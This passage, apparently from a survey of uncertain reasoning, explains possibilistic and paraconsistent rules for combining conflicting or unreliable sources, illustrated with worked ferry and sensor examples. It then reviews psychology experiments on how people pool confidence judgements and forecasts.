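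Jain and Basu separate two quantities that are the same in ordinary possibilistic logic. Contradictoriness is the highest certainty with which some claim in the collection is both true and false. Triviality is the certainty with which every claim follows, which equals one minus the highest possibility of any state. In their example, a self-driving car's camera detects a pedestrian with certainty 0.85, its radar detects no pedestrian with certainty 0.75, and its lidar, a laser sensor, detects a red light with certainty 0.9. A state in which the pedestrian is both present and absent and the light is red violates none of the three reports, so its possibility is 1 and triviality is 0. Contradictoriness is min(0.85, 0.75) = 0.75. They suggest that the car could switch to a cautious mode when contradictoriness reaches 0.5 and report a sensor failure when triviality is above 0.

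The example doesn't show that the new logic is needed, because ordinary possibilistic logic also keeps the red light, whose certainty of 0.9 exceeds the inconsistency degree of 0.75. The two methods would differ if the lidar's certainty were 0.7. The ordinary method would then drown the red light, whereas the paraconsistent one would keep it at 0.7, because every claim retains at least its reported level. The paraconsistent method likewise keeps the open café at 0.5 despite the dispute about the ferry.

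This protection weakens ordinary reasoning, even where no one disagrees. Suppose we are certain to degree 0.8 that the ferry either sailed or stayed at the north pier, and equally certain that it did not sail. In possibilistic logic, it follows with certainty 0.8 that the ferry is at the north pier. In Jain and Basu's logic, that conclusion has certainty 0, because "the ferry sailed" might be both true and false, which would satisfy both premises wherever the ferry is. To recover the conclusion, someone has to add a premise that "the ferry sailed" is consistent, with its own certainty level. The listener must then judge in advance which claims are safe from contradiction. In the pedestrian example, the logic leaves certainties of 0.85 for and 0.75 against, and the car's controller still has to decide whether to brake.

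## Other possibilistic rules for unreliable or conflicting sources

The min rule assumes that every source is reliable. That is doubtful when one source is certain to degree 0.8 that the ferry sailed and another is certain to degree 0.6 that it did not. If we apply the min rule anyway and normalise by division, "sailed" is certain to degree 0.5. Other rules make weaker assumptions, and most give a different answer. To keep the results comparable, the calculations here also normalise by division whenever a combined distribution has no value of 1.

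### Discounting an unreliable source

Suppose the listener is certain only to degree λ that a source is reliable. The argument from its report to the claim then has an extra premise, that the source is reliable, and a conclusion is only as certain as its weakest premise. A report at level α therefore supports the claim to degree min(α, λ). For possibility degrees, the same cap is

π′(s) = max(π(s), 1 − λ).

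If the first source has a reliability of 0.5, its distribution changes from (1, 0.2) to (1, 0.5). The min rule combines this with the second source's (0.4, 1) to give (0.4, 0.5), and dividing both values by 0.5 gives (0.8, 1). This reverses the verdict, and the listener is now certain to degree 0.2 that the ferry did not sail. A reliability of 0.6 produces a tie, and any lower value favours the second source.

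The result depends on the source's reliability, which the reports don't supply. Dubois and Prade (1994), in *La fusion d'informations imprécises*, mention that it can come from a manufacturer's data for a sensor, or from test questions with known answers for an expert. The cap lowers only reports above the source's reliability, so a source with a reliability of 0.5 that reports 0.4 keeps its full 0.4. Shafer's discounting, from the theory of belief functions, instead multiplies every report by the reliability, so 0.8 becomes 0.4 and 0.4 becomes 0.2. However, multiplication has no meaning on the ordinal reading.

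Sometimes the listener knows only which source is more reliable. If the sources share no scale, Benferhat and colleagues suggest keeping the more reliable source's ranking of the states and using the other source only to break ties, a method that social choice theorists call dictatorship. If the sources do share a scale, Dubois and Prade cap the less reliable source's certainty levels at one minus the inconsistency degree. In their example, an identity card showing a person's age should override the inference that a bald man is probably over fifty. If the first ferry source has priority, the second source's 0.6 falls to 0.4, and "sailed" is certain to degree 0.67. If the sources contradict each other totally, the cap is 0 and the less reliable source has no effect.

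### Assuming that at least one source is right

A listener who thinks that one of the sources is wrong, but does not know which, can use the disjunctive rule:

π(s) = max(π₁(s), π₂(s)).

For the conflicting reports, the disjunctive rule gives (1, 1), which leaves no certainty either way. It still preserves whatever the sources agree on. In the earlier example, the sources disputed the sailing but were both certain to degree 0.5 that the café was open. The min rule drowned the café claim, while the disjunctive rule keeps it at 0.5.

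When all the sources are reliable, the rule discards useful information because it keeps only the lowest certainty level. A single uninformative source removes all certainty, and each further source can only make the result vaguer. Dubois and Prade therefore consider the assumption that just one source in a large group is reliable to be far too weak.

The disjunctive rule is also useful when no source is wrong. Dubois, Prade and Smets (2001) distinguish reports that rule things out from case reports, which show that something can happen. If one deckhand has seen the ferry use the north pier and another has seen it use the south pier, both piers are possible, so the listener should accept the union of the two reports.

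### Averaging possibility degrees

Averaging the two distributions gives (0.7, 0.6). Dividing both values by 0.7 gives (1, 0.86), which makes "sailed" certain to degree 0.14. Dubois and Prade accept averaging when the sources behave like repeated outputs of one random source, as when a single instrument takes several readings. They reject it for experts or different kinds of sensor, some of which may be wrong. They think the task in that case is to find out which source is right, and that compromise suits preferences better than facts.

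As in linear pooling, an uninformed source weakens an informed one, so averaging (1, 0.2) with (1, 1) lowers the certainty of "sailed" from 0.8 to 0.4. Averaging can also reverse a conclusion that the sources share. Suppose the states are "on time", "late" and "did not sail", and two sources report (1, 0, 0.9) and (0, 1, 0.9). Each is certain to degree 0.1 that the ferry sailed. Their average is (0.5, 0.5, 0.9), which, after rescaling to a maximum of 1, makes "did not sail" certain to degree 0.44.

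### Rules that adapt to the conflict

Reinforcement suits independent sources that agree, and the disjunctive rule suits sources that contradict each other. Benferhat and colleagues define an adaptive rule that uses the disjunctive rule if the inconsistency degree is 1, and a reinforcement rule such as the product rule otherwise. The inconsistency degree of the ferry reports is 0.6, so the product rule applies and "sailed" is certain to degree 0.5.

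The switch from the product rule to the disjunctive rule is abrupt. If the first source is fully certain that the ferry sailed and the second is certain to degree 0.99 that it did not, the product rule gives "sailed" a certainty of 1. If the second source's certainty rises to 1, the disjunctive rule applies instead and the certainty of "sailed" drops to 0.

Dubois and Prade's adaptive rule changes gradually. It treats the inconsistency degree c as the possibility that one of the sources is wrong:

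π(s) = max(lowest(s)/(1 − c), min(c, highest(s))),

where lowest(s) and highest(s) are the lowest and highest possibilities that any source gives the state. For the ferry reports, the first term is (1, 0.5) and the second is (0.6, 0.6), so the result is (1, 0.6) and "sailed" is certain to degree 0.4. In the example of near-total conflict, the certainty is 0.01 instead of 1. The price is associativity, so the listener has to combine all the reports at once.

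With many sources, a total contradiction becomes likely, and this rule then reduces to the disjunctive rule. Dubois and Prade therefore also consider the case where j of the k sources are assumed reliable, without saying which. The listener applies the min rule within every group of j sources, then combines the groups' results with the disjunctive rule. Each state gets the jth highest of the possibilities the sources give it, so the calculation only requires ranking those possibilities.

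This makes a large difference in the case where one source supported "sailed" at 0.8 and ten opposed it at 0.6. If all eleven are reliable, the min rule favours "sailed". If the listener assumes that only ten are, the distribution becomes (0.4, 1), and "did not sail" is certain to degree 0.6. The result is the same for any assumed number of reliable sources from two to ten. But because the rule depends on how many sources agree, ten people repeating one rumour would also outvote the better-informed source.

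The listener still has to choose j. Dubois and Prade estimate it from the reports, using the sizes of two groups. The first is the largest group whose members all consider the same state fully possible, which here is the ten opponents. The second is the largest group whose members all give the same state a possibility above 0, which is all eleven sources. They put the distributions for these two group sizes into the gradual rule, in place of highest(s) and lowest(s). The result is again (1, 0.6), so the single source still prevails with a certainty of 0.4. Estimating the number of reliable sources this way favors the assumption that every source is right, and so gives the same result as the min rule.

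### Combining within consistent groups

Logicians use a different method for contradictory premises. They find every maximal consistent group, which is a consistent group of premises that would become contradictory if any other premise were added, and accept what follows from every such group. When each source names a set of possible states, this means taking the intersection of the sets within each group, then the union of the results.

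Destercke, Dubois and Chojnacki (2007), in *Possibilistic information fusion using maximal coherent subsets*, extend the method to possibility distributions by applying it separately at each possibility level. At level t, a source's set contains the states to which it gives a possibility of at least t. Suppose that three sources report on whether the ferry sailed on time, sailed late or did not sail:

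- The first is certain to degree 0.8 that it sailed, which gives (1, 1, 0.2).
- The second is certain to degree 0.7 that it did not sail on time, which gives (0.3, 1, 1).
- The third is certain to degree 0.6 that it did not sail, which gives (0.4, 0.4, 1).

| Levels | First source | Second source | Third source | Combined set | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | any state | any state | any state | any state | 0.2 |
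| 0.2 to 0.3 | on time or late | any state | any state | on time or late | 0.1 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | on time or late | late or did not sail | any state | late | 0.1 |
| 0.4 to 1 | on time or late | late or did not sail | did not sail | late or did not sail | 0.6 |

In the last row, the first and third sources contradict each other, but the second is compatible with both. The first two sources together imply "late", and the last two imply "did not sail". The combined set contains both states and excludes "on time", which neither group supports.

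The weight of each row is the range of levels it covers, so the result is a belief function. Adding up the weights of the sets that contain each state gives the distribution (0.3, 1, 0.8). The claim that the ferry did not sail on time keeps its certainty of 0.7, and "sailed" has a certainty of 0.2. The min rule gives (0.3, 0.4, 0.2). After division, the claim that the ferry was not on time has a certainty of only 0.25, although nobody disputes it. The disjunctive rule gives (1, 1, 1), which reduces the certainty of that claim to 0.

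For the original two reports, the method makes "sailed" certain to degree 0.2. Normalising the min rule's result by addition gives the same answer, because the combined set contains both states at every level where the two sources contradict each other. Repeating a report does not affect the result, since a copy joins the same groups as the original, so ten independent opposing sources that give the same report have no more influence than one.

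The method gives the same result as the min rule if all the sources find the same state fully possible, and the same result as the disjunctive rule if every two sources contradict each other completely. It needs no reliability figures, but like the adaptive rules, it requires all the reports at once. The listener also loses some information by turning the belief function into a single distribution. In the example, the final distribution makes "late" certain to degree 0.2, but the belief function supports it only to degree 0.1.

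The method works particularly well for numerical estimates. Destercke and colleagues combine four sources that each give a wide and a narrow interval for one quantity. At level 0.5, the first two sources agree on the range from 2 to 4.5, and the last three agree on 7.5 to 9. The final distribution has peaks at 4 and around 8. An average of the estimates would probably fall between these peaks, where the sources agree least. Finding the groups of sources that agree takes a single pass through the sorted end points of the intervals, but it can take exponential time when the sources give logical formulas.

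Dubois, Liu, Ma and Prade (2016), in *The basic principles of uncertain information fusion*, look for principles that apply to every way of representing uncertainty, including sets, logic, possibility distributions, belief functions and sets of probabilities. In their framework, a report ranks values by plausibility and rules out the impossible ones. Their principles concern how informative the reports are, whether each is internally consistent, and whether they are consistent with one another.

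They conclude that the right rule depends on what a source means by a set of values. If the set contains everything the source does not rule out, their principles justify using maximal consistent groups. If it contains only the most plausible values, the problem resembles merging logical claims. The difference matters when two sets do not overlap. If one source says the ferry was "on time", another says it "did not sail", and each has ruled out everything else, at least one of them is wrong. If they have only named the most likely outcome, both may allow that the ferry sailed late.

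### Which postulates the rules satisfy

Benferhat and colleagues compare the rules using a list of postulates they adapted from work on merging ungraded claims. Every rule they consider satisfies the postulate that only the content of a report matters, not its wording. The table covers the other postulates, using the arithmetic average as the averaging rule.

| Postulate | Min rule | Product rule | Disjunctive rule | Averaging |
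|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is not a total contradiction | Unless the reports are | Unless the reports are | Yes | Yes |
| Consistent reports yield exactly the claims they jointly imply | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Neither of two conflicting reports prevails in full | No | No | Yes | Yes, if levels count |
| Merging everyone adds nothing to two consistent subgroup results | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
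| Merging everyone loses nothing from two consistent subgroup results | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if levels do not count |
| A claim that both sources support survives | No | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| Repeating a report makes no difference | Yes | No | Yes | Only if copies merge first |
| A report prevails if repeated often enough | No | Yes | No | No |

The two rows on subgroups concern a listener who first merges the sources in two separate groups. If the two results are consistent, combining them should give the same conclusions as merging all the sources at once. The product rule fails one half of this requirement because merging all the sources at once can add certainty to claims such as "A or B". The disjunctive rule fails the other half because it keeps only "A or B" from separate reports of A and B.

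The original analysis lists averaging as satisfying all three of those postulates, without these qualifications. Averaging the conflicting ferry reports still favours "sailed", so the first report fails to prevail only in the sense that its level falls. But if a drop in level counts, averaging also loses something from consistent results, since it reduces reports of A at 0.8 and B at 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.15. Repeated reports also shift the average when the sources differ, unless the listener merges the copies first.

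No rule can satisfy both of the last two postulates, because the first requires that repetition never matter and the second requires that it eventually decide the question. The postulates about consistent reports and shared claims are compatible. None of the four rules always satisfies both, but combining within consistent groups does. When the reports are consistent, this method is the same as the min rule, which keeps everything they jointly imply. If every source is certain of a claim at least to degree γ, then at all levels above 1 − γ every source's set contains only states in which the claim is true. The intersections and unions of these sets also contain only such states, so the claim keeps a certainty of at least γ.

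### Extending the rules to belief functions

Destercke and Dubois found that taking the lower total for each state does not always extend the min rule to belief functions. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Information Fusion on Possibilistic Structure*, avoid this problem by first converting each belief function into a possibility distribution over single states and a description of how the belief function spreads its weight over larger sets. The user chooses a rule for combining each part, such as the minimum, the product or the maximum, and then converts the result back. Zhou and colleagues prove that this method always produces a valid belief function, and that the combination is idempotent if both parts use a minimum or maximum.

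The method also works for ordinary probabilities. Suppose one source gives "on time", "late" and "did not sail" probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, and another gives them 0.10, 0.65 and 0.25. The possibility of a state with probability p is the sum of min(p, q) over the probabilities q of all the states, including p itself. This gives (1, 0.75, 0.45) for the first source and (0.3, 1, 0.6) for the second. Their minimum is (0.3, 0.75, 0.45). Dividing by the largest value, 0.75, and converting back gives probabilities of 0.13, 0.63 and 0.23, whereas multiplicative pooling gives 0.19, 0.68 and 0.13. Adding a copy of either report would change the product but not the minimum, so the method combines probabilities without counting copies twice.

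Zhou and colleagues tested several rules for combining three classifiers on five tasks, with data on wines, breast cancer and handwritten digits. Each classifier used a different part of the data, with some deliberate overlap. Average accuracy was 91.6% for the minimum, 90.9% for the product and 89.3% for majority voting. Two rules with a parameter that can be adjusted to make them more like the minimum or the product reached 91.8% and 91.9%. These differences are small compared with the variation between tasks, and no rule was best on all five. The minimum did better than the product on the three digit tasks and slightly worse on the other two.

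This gives users more options, but the assumptions behind some of them are harder to state. For example, using the product for single states and the maximum for larger sets does not correspond to any simple statement about which sources are reliable.

### Does the choice of rule decide the answer?

The rules disagree widely about the conflicting ferry reports:

| Rule | Assumption about the sources | Result |
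|---|---|---|
| First source has priority | The first is more reliable | 0.67 certain it sailed |
| Min rule | Both are reliable | 0.50 certain it sailed |
| Switching adaptive rule | Both are reliable unless they contradict each other completely | 0.50 certain it sailed |
| Gradual adaptive rule | The more they conflict, the likelier an error | 0.40 certain it sailed |
| Consistent groups | Sources that agree at a given level are right together | 0.20 certain it sailed |
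| Averaging | They are outputs of one random source | 0.14 certain it sailed |
| Disjunctive rule | At least one is right | No certainty either way |
| First source capped at 0.5 | The first has a reliability of 0.5 | 0.20 certain it did not sail |

A user with a preferred answer could look for a rule that produces it. The field's history adds to this worry. *Toward a General Framework for Information Fusion* (2013) notes that researchers usually justified new rules by pointing to cases where other rules gave bad results, and that each formalism acquired its own axioms.

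Dubois and Prade reply that no rule can suit every situation, because the right one depends on how reliable the sources are and how much they conflict. Pichon, Destercke and Burger make this precise in *A consistency-specificity trade-off to select source behavior in information fusion*, which derives rules for belief functions from explicit assumptions about each source. If a source is relevant and truthful, the listener accepts its report. If it is irrelevant, the listener learns nothing from it. If it is relevant but untruthful, the listener believes the opposite, so an untruthful second source would support "sailed" to degree 0.6.

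They also propose a procedure for choosing among assumptions when the listener knows little about the sources. The listener ranks the assumptions from strongest to weakest, starting with every source being reliable, and accepts the first one that leaves some state with a possibility above a threshold. They consider any threshold above 0.5 reasonable and recommend 0.8. For the ferry reports, the highest possibility is only 0.4 if both sources are assumed reliable, so the listener moves on to the assumption that one of them is right. This gives the same result as the disjunctive rule, so the listener reaches no verdict.

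The procedure limits the user's freedom but doesn't remove it, because a different list gives a different answer. For example, if the listener instead uses Shafer's discounting and lowers both sources' reliability together, the highest possibility reaches 0.8 when the reliability is one third, and "sailed" keeps a certainty of 0.08.

Bayesian updating offers similar freedom. With even starting odds, the ferry reports give "sailed" a probability of 0.73 if the listener takes both at face value. If the listener thinks the first source exaggerates, and that its report is only 1.2 times as probable if the ferry sailed as if it didn't, the probability falls to 0.44, and the verdict reverses as it does under the cap of 0.5. This freedom doesn't make Bayes' theorem arbitrary, because the listener has made a claim about the source that others can dispute or check against its record.

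This comparison supports discounting, the priority rules and the disjunctive rule, which all rest on checkable claims about the sources. It gives less support to the adaptive rules, which infer the sources' reliability from the reports themselves. A Bayesian can do that too, but must first decide how probable errors are and how they affect the reports. Bayes' theorem then determines how much a disagreement should lower trust in each source. In the adaptive rules, the formula fixes that relationship. Dubois and Prade's version sets the possibility of an error equal to the inconsistency degree, regardless of how often sources of that kind have been wrong.

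## Experiments on people who combine judgements or follow the most confident one

Experiments can measure how often the more confident of two people is right, and how people combine the reports they hear. People do not necessarily use the method that works best. They might follow the most confident source even when it misleads them, or average the reports when following that source would work better.

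### Choosing the more confident answer

In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (2012), the psychologist Asher Koriat tested how accurate people are when they follow the more confident person's answer. Participants answered two-choice questions alone and rated their confidence from 50%, a pure guess, to 100%. Koriat then matched people of similar accuracy into "virtual" pairs and took the more confident member's answer to each question.

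In the first study, 38 students saw two brief displays of striped patches on each of 256 trials and judged which display contained a patch with higher contrast than the rest. In the second, 60 students judged which of two European countries had the larger area or population. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Better member | Weaker member | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
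|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd patch | 67.8 | 67.0 | 69.9 | 64.9 |
| Country area | 78.4 | 77.9 | 81.4 | 74.9 |
| Country population | 79.7 | 79.4 | 82.0 | 77.1 |

The gains are small but consistent. In the patch task, the more confident answers were more accurate than the better member's own answers in 18 of the 19 pairs. Taking the most confident answer of three people raised accuracy further, to 71.9% for the patches, 83.4% for area and 83.0% for population.

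Before comparing the confidence ratings, Koriat rescaled them so that every participant had the same average and spread. Otherwise, a participant who habitually gave high ratings would have decided most disagreements. The rescaling puts the ratings on something like the shared scale that the max rule needs, although the unscaled ratings showed the same pattern in both studies.

When two people disagree, the max rule, averaging and multiplying the odds all select the more confident person's answer, so a choice that follows confidence doesn't show which method was used. With three people, the methods can give different answers. If two people give one answer 70% and a third gives the other answer 80%, the max rule selects the third person's answer, while averaging and multiplication select the pair's.

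Koriat compared the most confident of three people with the most confident of two, which doesn't show how well pooling all three judgements would have worked. Three people who are each right 67% of the time and err independently would reach 75% by majority vote. The students' errors were correlated, so a vote would have scored below 75%, and it might or might not have beaten 71.9%.

### Questions that most people get wrong

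For a third study, Koriat reanalysed two experiments that included many misleading items. In one, participants judged which of two irregular lines was longer, and in the other, which of two shapes had the larger area. The majority answer was right for 56 of the 80 items and wrong for the other 24.

| Items | Better member | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people right | 82.5% | 85.9% | 79.2% |
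| Most people wrong | 26.6% | 19.9% | 31.9% |

On the misleading items, the more confident answers were less accurate than those of either member, and choosing the less confident answer would have worked best. The pattern was similar when 40 students answered general-knowledge questions. Choosing the more confident answer raised accuracy from 80.6% to 85.6% on 35 questions that most people got right, and lowered it from 23.1% to 19.2% on 13 that most got wrong, although the second difference was not statistically reliable.

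Koriat explains the reversal with a model in which everyone draws a few considerations from a shared pool and feels more confident the more those considerations agree. Suppose that 70% of the considerations about Australia's capital favour Sydney over Canberra, and that each person draws five at random and goes with the majority. About 84% of people then answer Sydney. If someone who answers Sydney is paired with someone who answers Canberra, the Sydney supporter has the more one-sided draw 55% of the time, the Canberra supporter does 8% of the time, and otherwise they tie. Confidence therefore tends to be higher for the more popular answer, so it is a good guide to the truth only when most people are right.

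Larger groups make this worse. Among ten people, the chance that at least one draws five considerations for Sydney is 84%, compared with 2% for Canberra. These people report their evidence faithfully, but they draw it from a misleading stock of considerations, so their certainty levels are not the reliable constraints that the max rule assumes.

A listener who could recognise misleading questions would follow the less confident member on them, but usually nobody can tell in advance which questions are misleading. In the results for lines and shapes, following the more confident member gains 3.4 percentage points over the better member on ordinary items and loses 6.7 on misleading ones, so it gives a net gain as long as fewer than about a third of the items are misleading. Koriat chose the material to include many misleading items, so their share there is weak evidence of how common they are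 elsewhere.

The same method also works within one person, but more weakly. Fifty students judged the lines and shapes twice, a week apart. On the items that most people got right, taking each student's more confident answer gave 82.5% correct, compared with an average of 81.2% for the two sessions. The gain was smaller than in the study of pairs because one person's two answers correlated at 0.63, whereas those of two different people correlated at only 0.02. In *When Two Heads Are Better Than One and When They Can Be Worse*, Koriat (2015) calls the general pattern amplification, because following the most confident answer exaggerates whatever tendency the group already has.

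### Pairs who discuss their answers

Koriat took the patch task from an earlier study of people who did confer. In that study, *Optimally interacting minds* (2010), Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues had each member of a pair answer alone, then had them discuss any disagreement until they reached a joint decision. They measured the sensitivity of each member (s₁ and s₂) and of the pair, meaning how steeply performance improves as the odd patch becomes easier to see. They compared four models of what the members share.

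| What the members share | Predicted sensitivity of the pair |
|---|---|
| Only their answers, with a coin toss after a disagreement | (s₁ + s₂)/2 |
| Their answers, and a record of who is usually right | the higher of s₁ and s₂ |
| Their confidence on each trial | (s₁ + s₂)/√2 |
| What each of them saw and how reliable it was | √(s₁² + s₂²) |

In the first experiment, 15 pairs whose members had similar sensitivity were more sensitive than their better member, which ruled out the coin-toss and track-record models. The two remaining models predict nearly the same result for similar members but different results for dissimilar ones. The model in which members share only their confidence predicts that two equally sensitive people will be about 41% more sensitive together than alone. It also predicts that a pair will do worse than its better member if the other member's sensitivity is less than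 about 0.41 times the better member's.

To produce such pairs, Bahrami and colleagues secretly added visual noise to some displays in a second experiment with 11 pairs. Pairs gained when both members had the same amount of noise. They did not gain reliably when only one member had noise, and most of those with a sensitivity ratio below 0.4 did worse than their better member. These results fit the model of shared confidence.

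Further experiments tested the effects of sharing confidence and receiving feedback separately. Fourteen pairs who learned the right answer after every trial, but could tell each other only their choices, did no better than their better member. Eleven pairs who talked but never learned the right answer outperformed their better member.

The formula for shared confidence follows from two assumptions. Each person's confidence is the strength of the signal divided by that person's own visual noise, and the pair adds the two confidence levels, with opposite signs for opposite answers. When the two people disagree, the sum has the sign of the larger level, so the pair adopts the more confident member's answer, as in Koriat's method.

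This also explains why unequal pairs do badly. The less sensitive member can feel as confident as the other on weaker evidence, so their confidence levels are not on the same scale. If the pair multiplied each member's confidence by that member's sensitivity before adding, it would reach the sensitivity in the last row of the table, which is never below that of the better member.

### The level attached to the chosen answer

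Koriat's study and the one by Bahrami and colleagues measured whether the chosen answers were right, but neither tested the certainty level that the max rule would assign to those answers. A rule can usually select the right answer and still assign it the wrong level, for example by turning every report above 50% into complete certainty.

Koriat reports that the analysis of disagreements in the patch task used an average of 198 ratings per pair, or two ratings for each of 99 trials. Together with the accuracy figures, this implies that the more confident member was right in only about 56% of the disagreements. When the members agreed, they were right about 78% of the time.

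The average confidence rating was 76% among participants who were right and 70% among those who were wrong. A listener who kept the more confident member's level after a disagreement would therefore probably have been too certain. This counts against normalising by raising only the highest possibility to 1, because that method keeps the level. Normalising by division or addition lowers it, but these figures don't show which lowers it by the right amount.

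The 78% for agreements is well above the members' separate accuracy of 67%, and close to the 81% that multiplying the odds would give for two independent sources. This looks like corroboration, which the max rule does not count. But it does not refute the rule, because people tend to agree on easy trials and may have reported higher levels on them, so the higher of the two levels could itself have been about 78%.

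A direct test would sort the trials by the certainty levels people reported and count how often they were right. For example, if two people who agreed and both reported 70% were right about 70% of the time, that would support keeping the highest level, while a figure near 84% would support multiplying the odds. Neither rule would correctly predict accuracy on the misleading questions.

Litvinova, Herzog and Hertwig (2016) studied several confidence judgements made by the same person. They compared keeping the highest judgement with averaging them, and concluded that people unsure about their environment are safer if they always average.

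### Pooling experts' estimates

Engineers often have to ask experts to estimate quantities for which there is little data, such as the failure rate of a component. Sandri, Dubois and Kalfsbeek (1995), in *Elicitation, assessment, and pooling of expert judgments using possibility theory*, argue that individuals can seldom supply information as detailed as a probability distribution, and represent their opinions by possibility distributions instead. They assess experts on calibration, measured by membership grades, and on precision, measured by how wide a range of values the distribution leaves possible. Their choice of pooling rule depends on what they assume about the experts. They also compared two computer systems for analysing expert opinion in an experiment. The work tests elicitation, scoring and pooling together, so its results do not isolate the effect of the max rule.

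The usual probabilistic procedure, Cooke's classical model, weights experts by their calibration and informativeness on seed questions with known answers. Rohmer and Chojnacki (2021), in *Forecast of environment systems using expert judgements*, compared it with a possibilistic model. Kenyeres, Abonyi and Kummer (2025), in *Probabilistic or possibilistic expert knowledge modeling?*, report that this comparison found no significant difference in average performance across many datasets.

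Kenyeres and colleagues suspected that the average hid opposite results in different cases. They asked ten experts to give ranges for nine properties of a manual waste-sorting system, such as the composition of the feed and the purity of the product. The probabilistic method spreads a probability of 1 evenly over each range, so a range 2 units wide has a density of 0.5 and one 10 units wide has a density of 0.1. When the ranges are pooled, the narrow one produces a peak. The possibilistic method gives both ranges a possibility of 1.

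The probabilistic method had smaller errors where narrower ranges were more accurate, and the possibilistic method had smaller errors where they were less accurate. Nine properties and one group of experts are limited evidence for a general rule, but as in Koriat's results, the value of following confidence depended on whether confidence went with accuracy. Here, though, the probabilistic method favours the confident expert. The study therefore supports possibilistic pooling only as a way to give narrow ranges less influence, whereas the max rule gives high certainty levels more influence.

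### When advisers give the same forecast

Researchers who study advice examine how listeners combine forecasts, whether or not the result is accurate. *Combining Probability Forecasts* (Mislavsky and Gaertig, 2022) reports eight studies, with 7,334 participants, that compared numerical forecasts with verbal ones. People who heard two numerical forecasts usually gave an estimate near the average of the two. Those who heard "likely" from two advisers more often concluded that the event was "very likely", which Mislavsky and Gaertig call counting.

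In one study, according to Chicago Booth's summary of the research, two fictional advisers both said it was "rather likely" that a stock's price would be higher a year later, which was 7 on a scale from 1 to 10. Just over 29% of participants who saw these words then chose 8 or more, compared with about 10% of those who saw numbers. The difference between words and numbers also appeared with more than two advisers and when participants bet money on a football game.

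These studies test idempotence. The majority who stayed at 7 could have been following the max rule, averaging, or repeating what they had heard. The minority who went above 7 treated the forecasts as reinforcing each other, which neither rule allows. Even when the forecasts were in words, many participants did not do this.

In *Combining verbal forecasts*, Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022) repeated the stock experiment with 597 people and found that the effect depends on what a phrase draws attention to. On average, participants took "a chance" to mean about 42% and "not completely certain" to mean about 52%, but hearing "a chance" twice raised their estimates and hearing "not completely certain" twice lowered them. A rule that uses only the level of each report cannot explain this, because the phrase with the lower level raised estimates. Numerical forecasts also reinforced each other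 slightly in this experiment, even at 30–40%.

People give some weight to whether advisers rely on the same evidence. In *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, Strueder and Windschitl (2024) asked 241 people to estimate a tennis pair's chances after hearing one scout's forecast, and again after hearing the same forecast from a second scout. Either both scouts had watched both players, or each had watched a different player. On a nine-point scale, the second forecast moved estimates towards certainty by an average of 0.22 points when both scouts had watched both players, and by 0.38 when each had watched a different one.

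The max rule would have produced no movement in either case. The participants moved in the direction that independent evidence justifies, but not far. The format mattered at least as much, with average movements of 0.45 for words and 0.15 for numbers. Earlier studies had mostly found people insensitive to shared evidence. Strueder and Windschitl made the overlap unusually obvious, so their result may not apply to ordinary advice.

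### When the forecasts differ

The max rule and averaging predict different responses to two forecasts of unequal strength. In a second study by Strueder and Windschitl, 238 people heard forecasts one step apart, such as 70% and 80%, with the stronger forecast first on about half of the trials. Someone who hears 80% and then 70% should stay at 80% under the max rule but move to 75% under averaging. Someone who hears the weaker forecast first should move towards certainty under both rules. The table compares these predictions with what participants did after the second forecast.

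| Change in the estimate | Max rule | Averaging | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards certainty | 50% of trials | 50% | 42% |
| None | 50% | 0% | 37% |
| Away from certainty | 0% | 50% | 20% |

Neither rule fits the results well. Under the max rule, nobody should have become less certain, but people did on a fifth of the trials. Some of this was probably noise, because in the first study estimates fell on 8% of trials even though the two forecasts were identical.

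The many unchanged estimates are weak evidence for the max rule, because averaging would shift an answer by less than half a point on the nine-point scale, which a participant could easily round to no change. The group may also have included people who average, people who keep the stronger forecast and people who reinforce. Finding out would require larger gaps between the forecasts and an analysis of each person's answers.

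### Judging compound claims

*Testing the descriptive validity of possibility theory in human judgments of uncertainty* (Raufaste, da Silva Neves and Mariné, 2003) starts from many findings that people's degrees of belief fit probability theory poorly, and reports four experiments on whether possibility theory fits them better. The useful cases are those where the two theories make different predictions, because a poor fit with probability theory does not by itself support possibility theory.

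In an earlier experiment, reported in *Empirical Evaluation of Possibility Theory in Human Radiological Diagnosis*, Raufaste and Da Silva Neves (1998) showed 24 films to four experienced radiologists and recorded their diagnoses and their confidence in them. The radiologists' confidence in conjunctions fitted the minimum of their confidence in the parts and differed significantly from the product. A radiologist with confidence 0.8 in one finding and 0.7 in another would therefore be expected to have confidence of about 0.7 in both together, rather than 0.56. Judgements about "or" did not distinguish possibility theory from probability theory.

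The result fits the possibilistic law for "and", but it is also compatible with probability theory. Multiplying the probabilities is correct only for independent claims, and findings on the same film often occur together. If one finding is present whenever the other is, the probability of both equals the minimum of their two probabilities. The radiologists gave the same ratings whether the experimenters asked for subjective probabilities or possibilistic measures, so the ratings alone are not enough to tell which kind of degree they had in mind.

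The experiment also concerns one person's confidence in several claims, whereas the max rule combines several people's confidence in one claim. A radiologist who is only as confident in "A and B" as in the less certain of the two claims might still become more confident in a diagnosis when a colleague independently reaches it.
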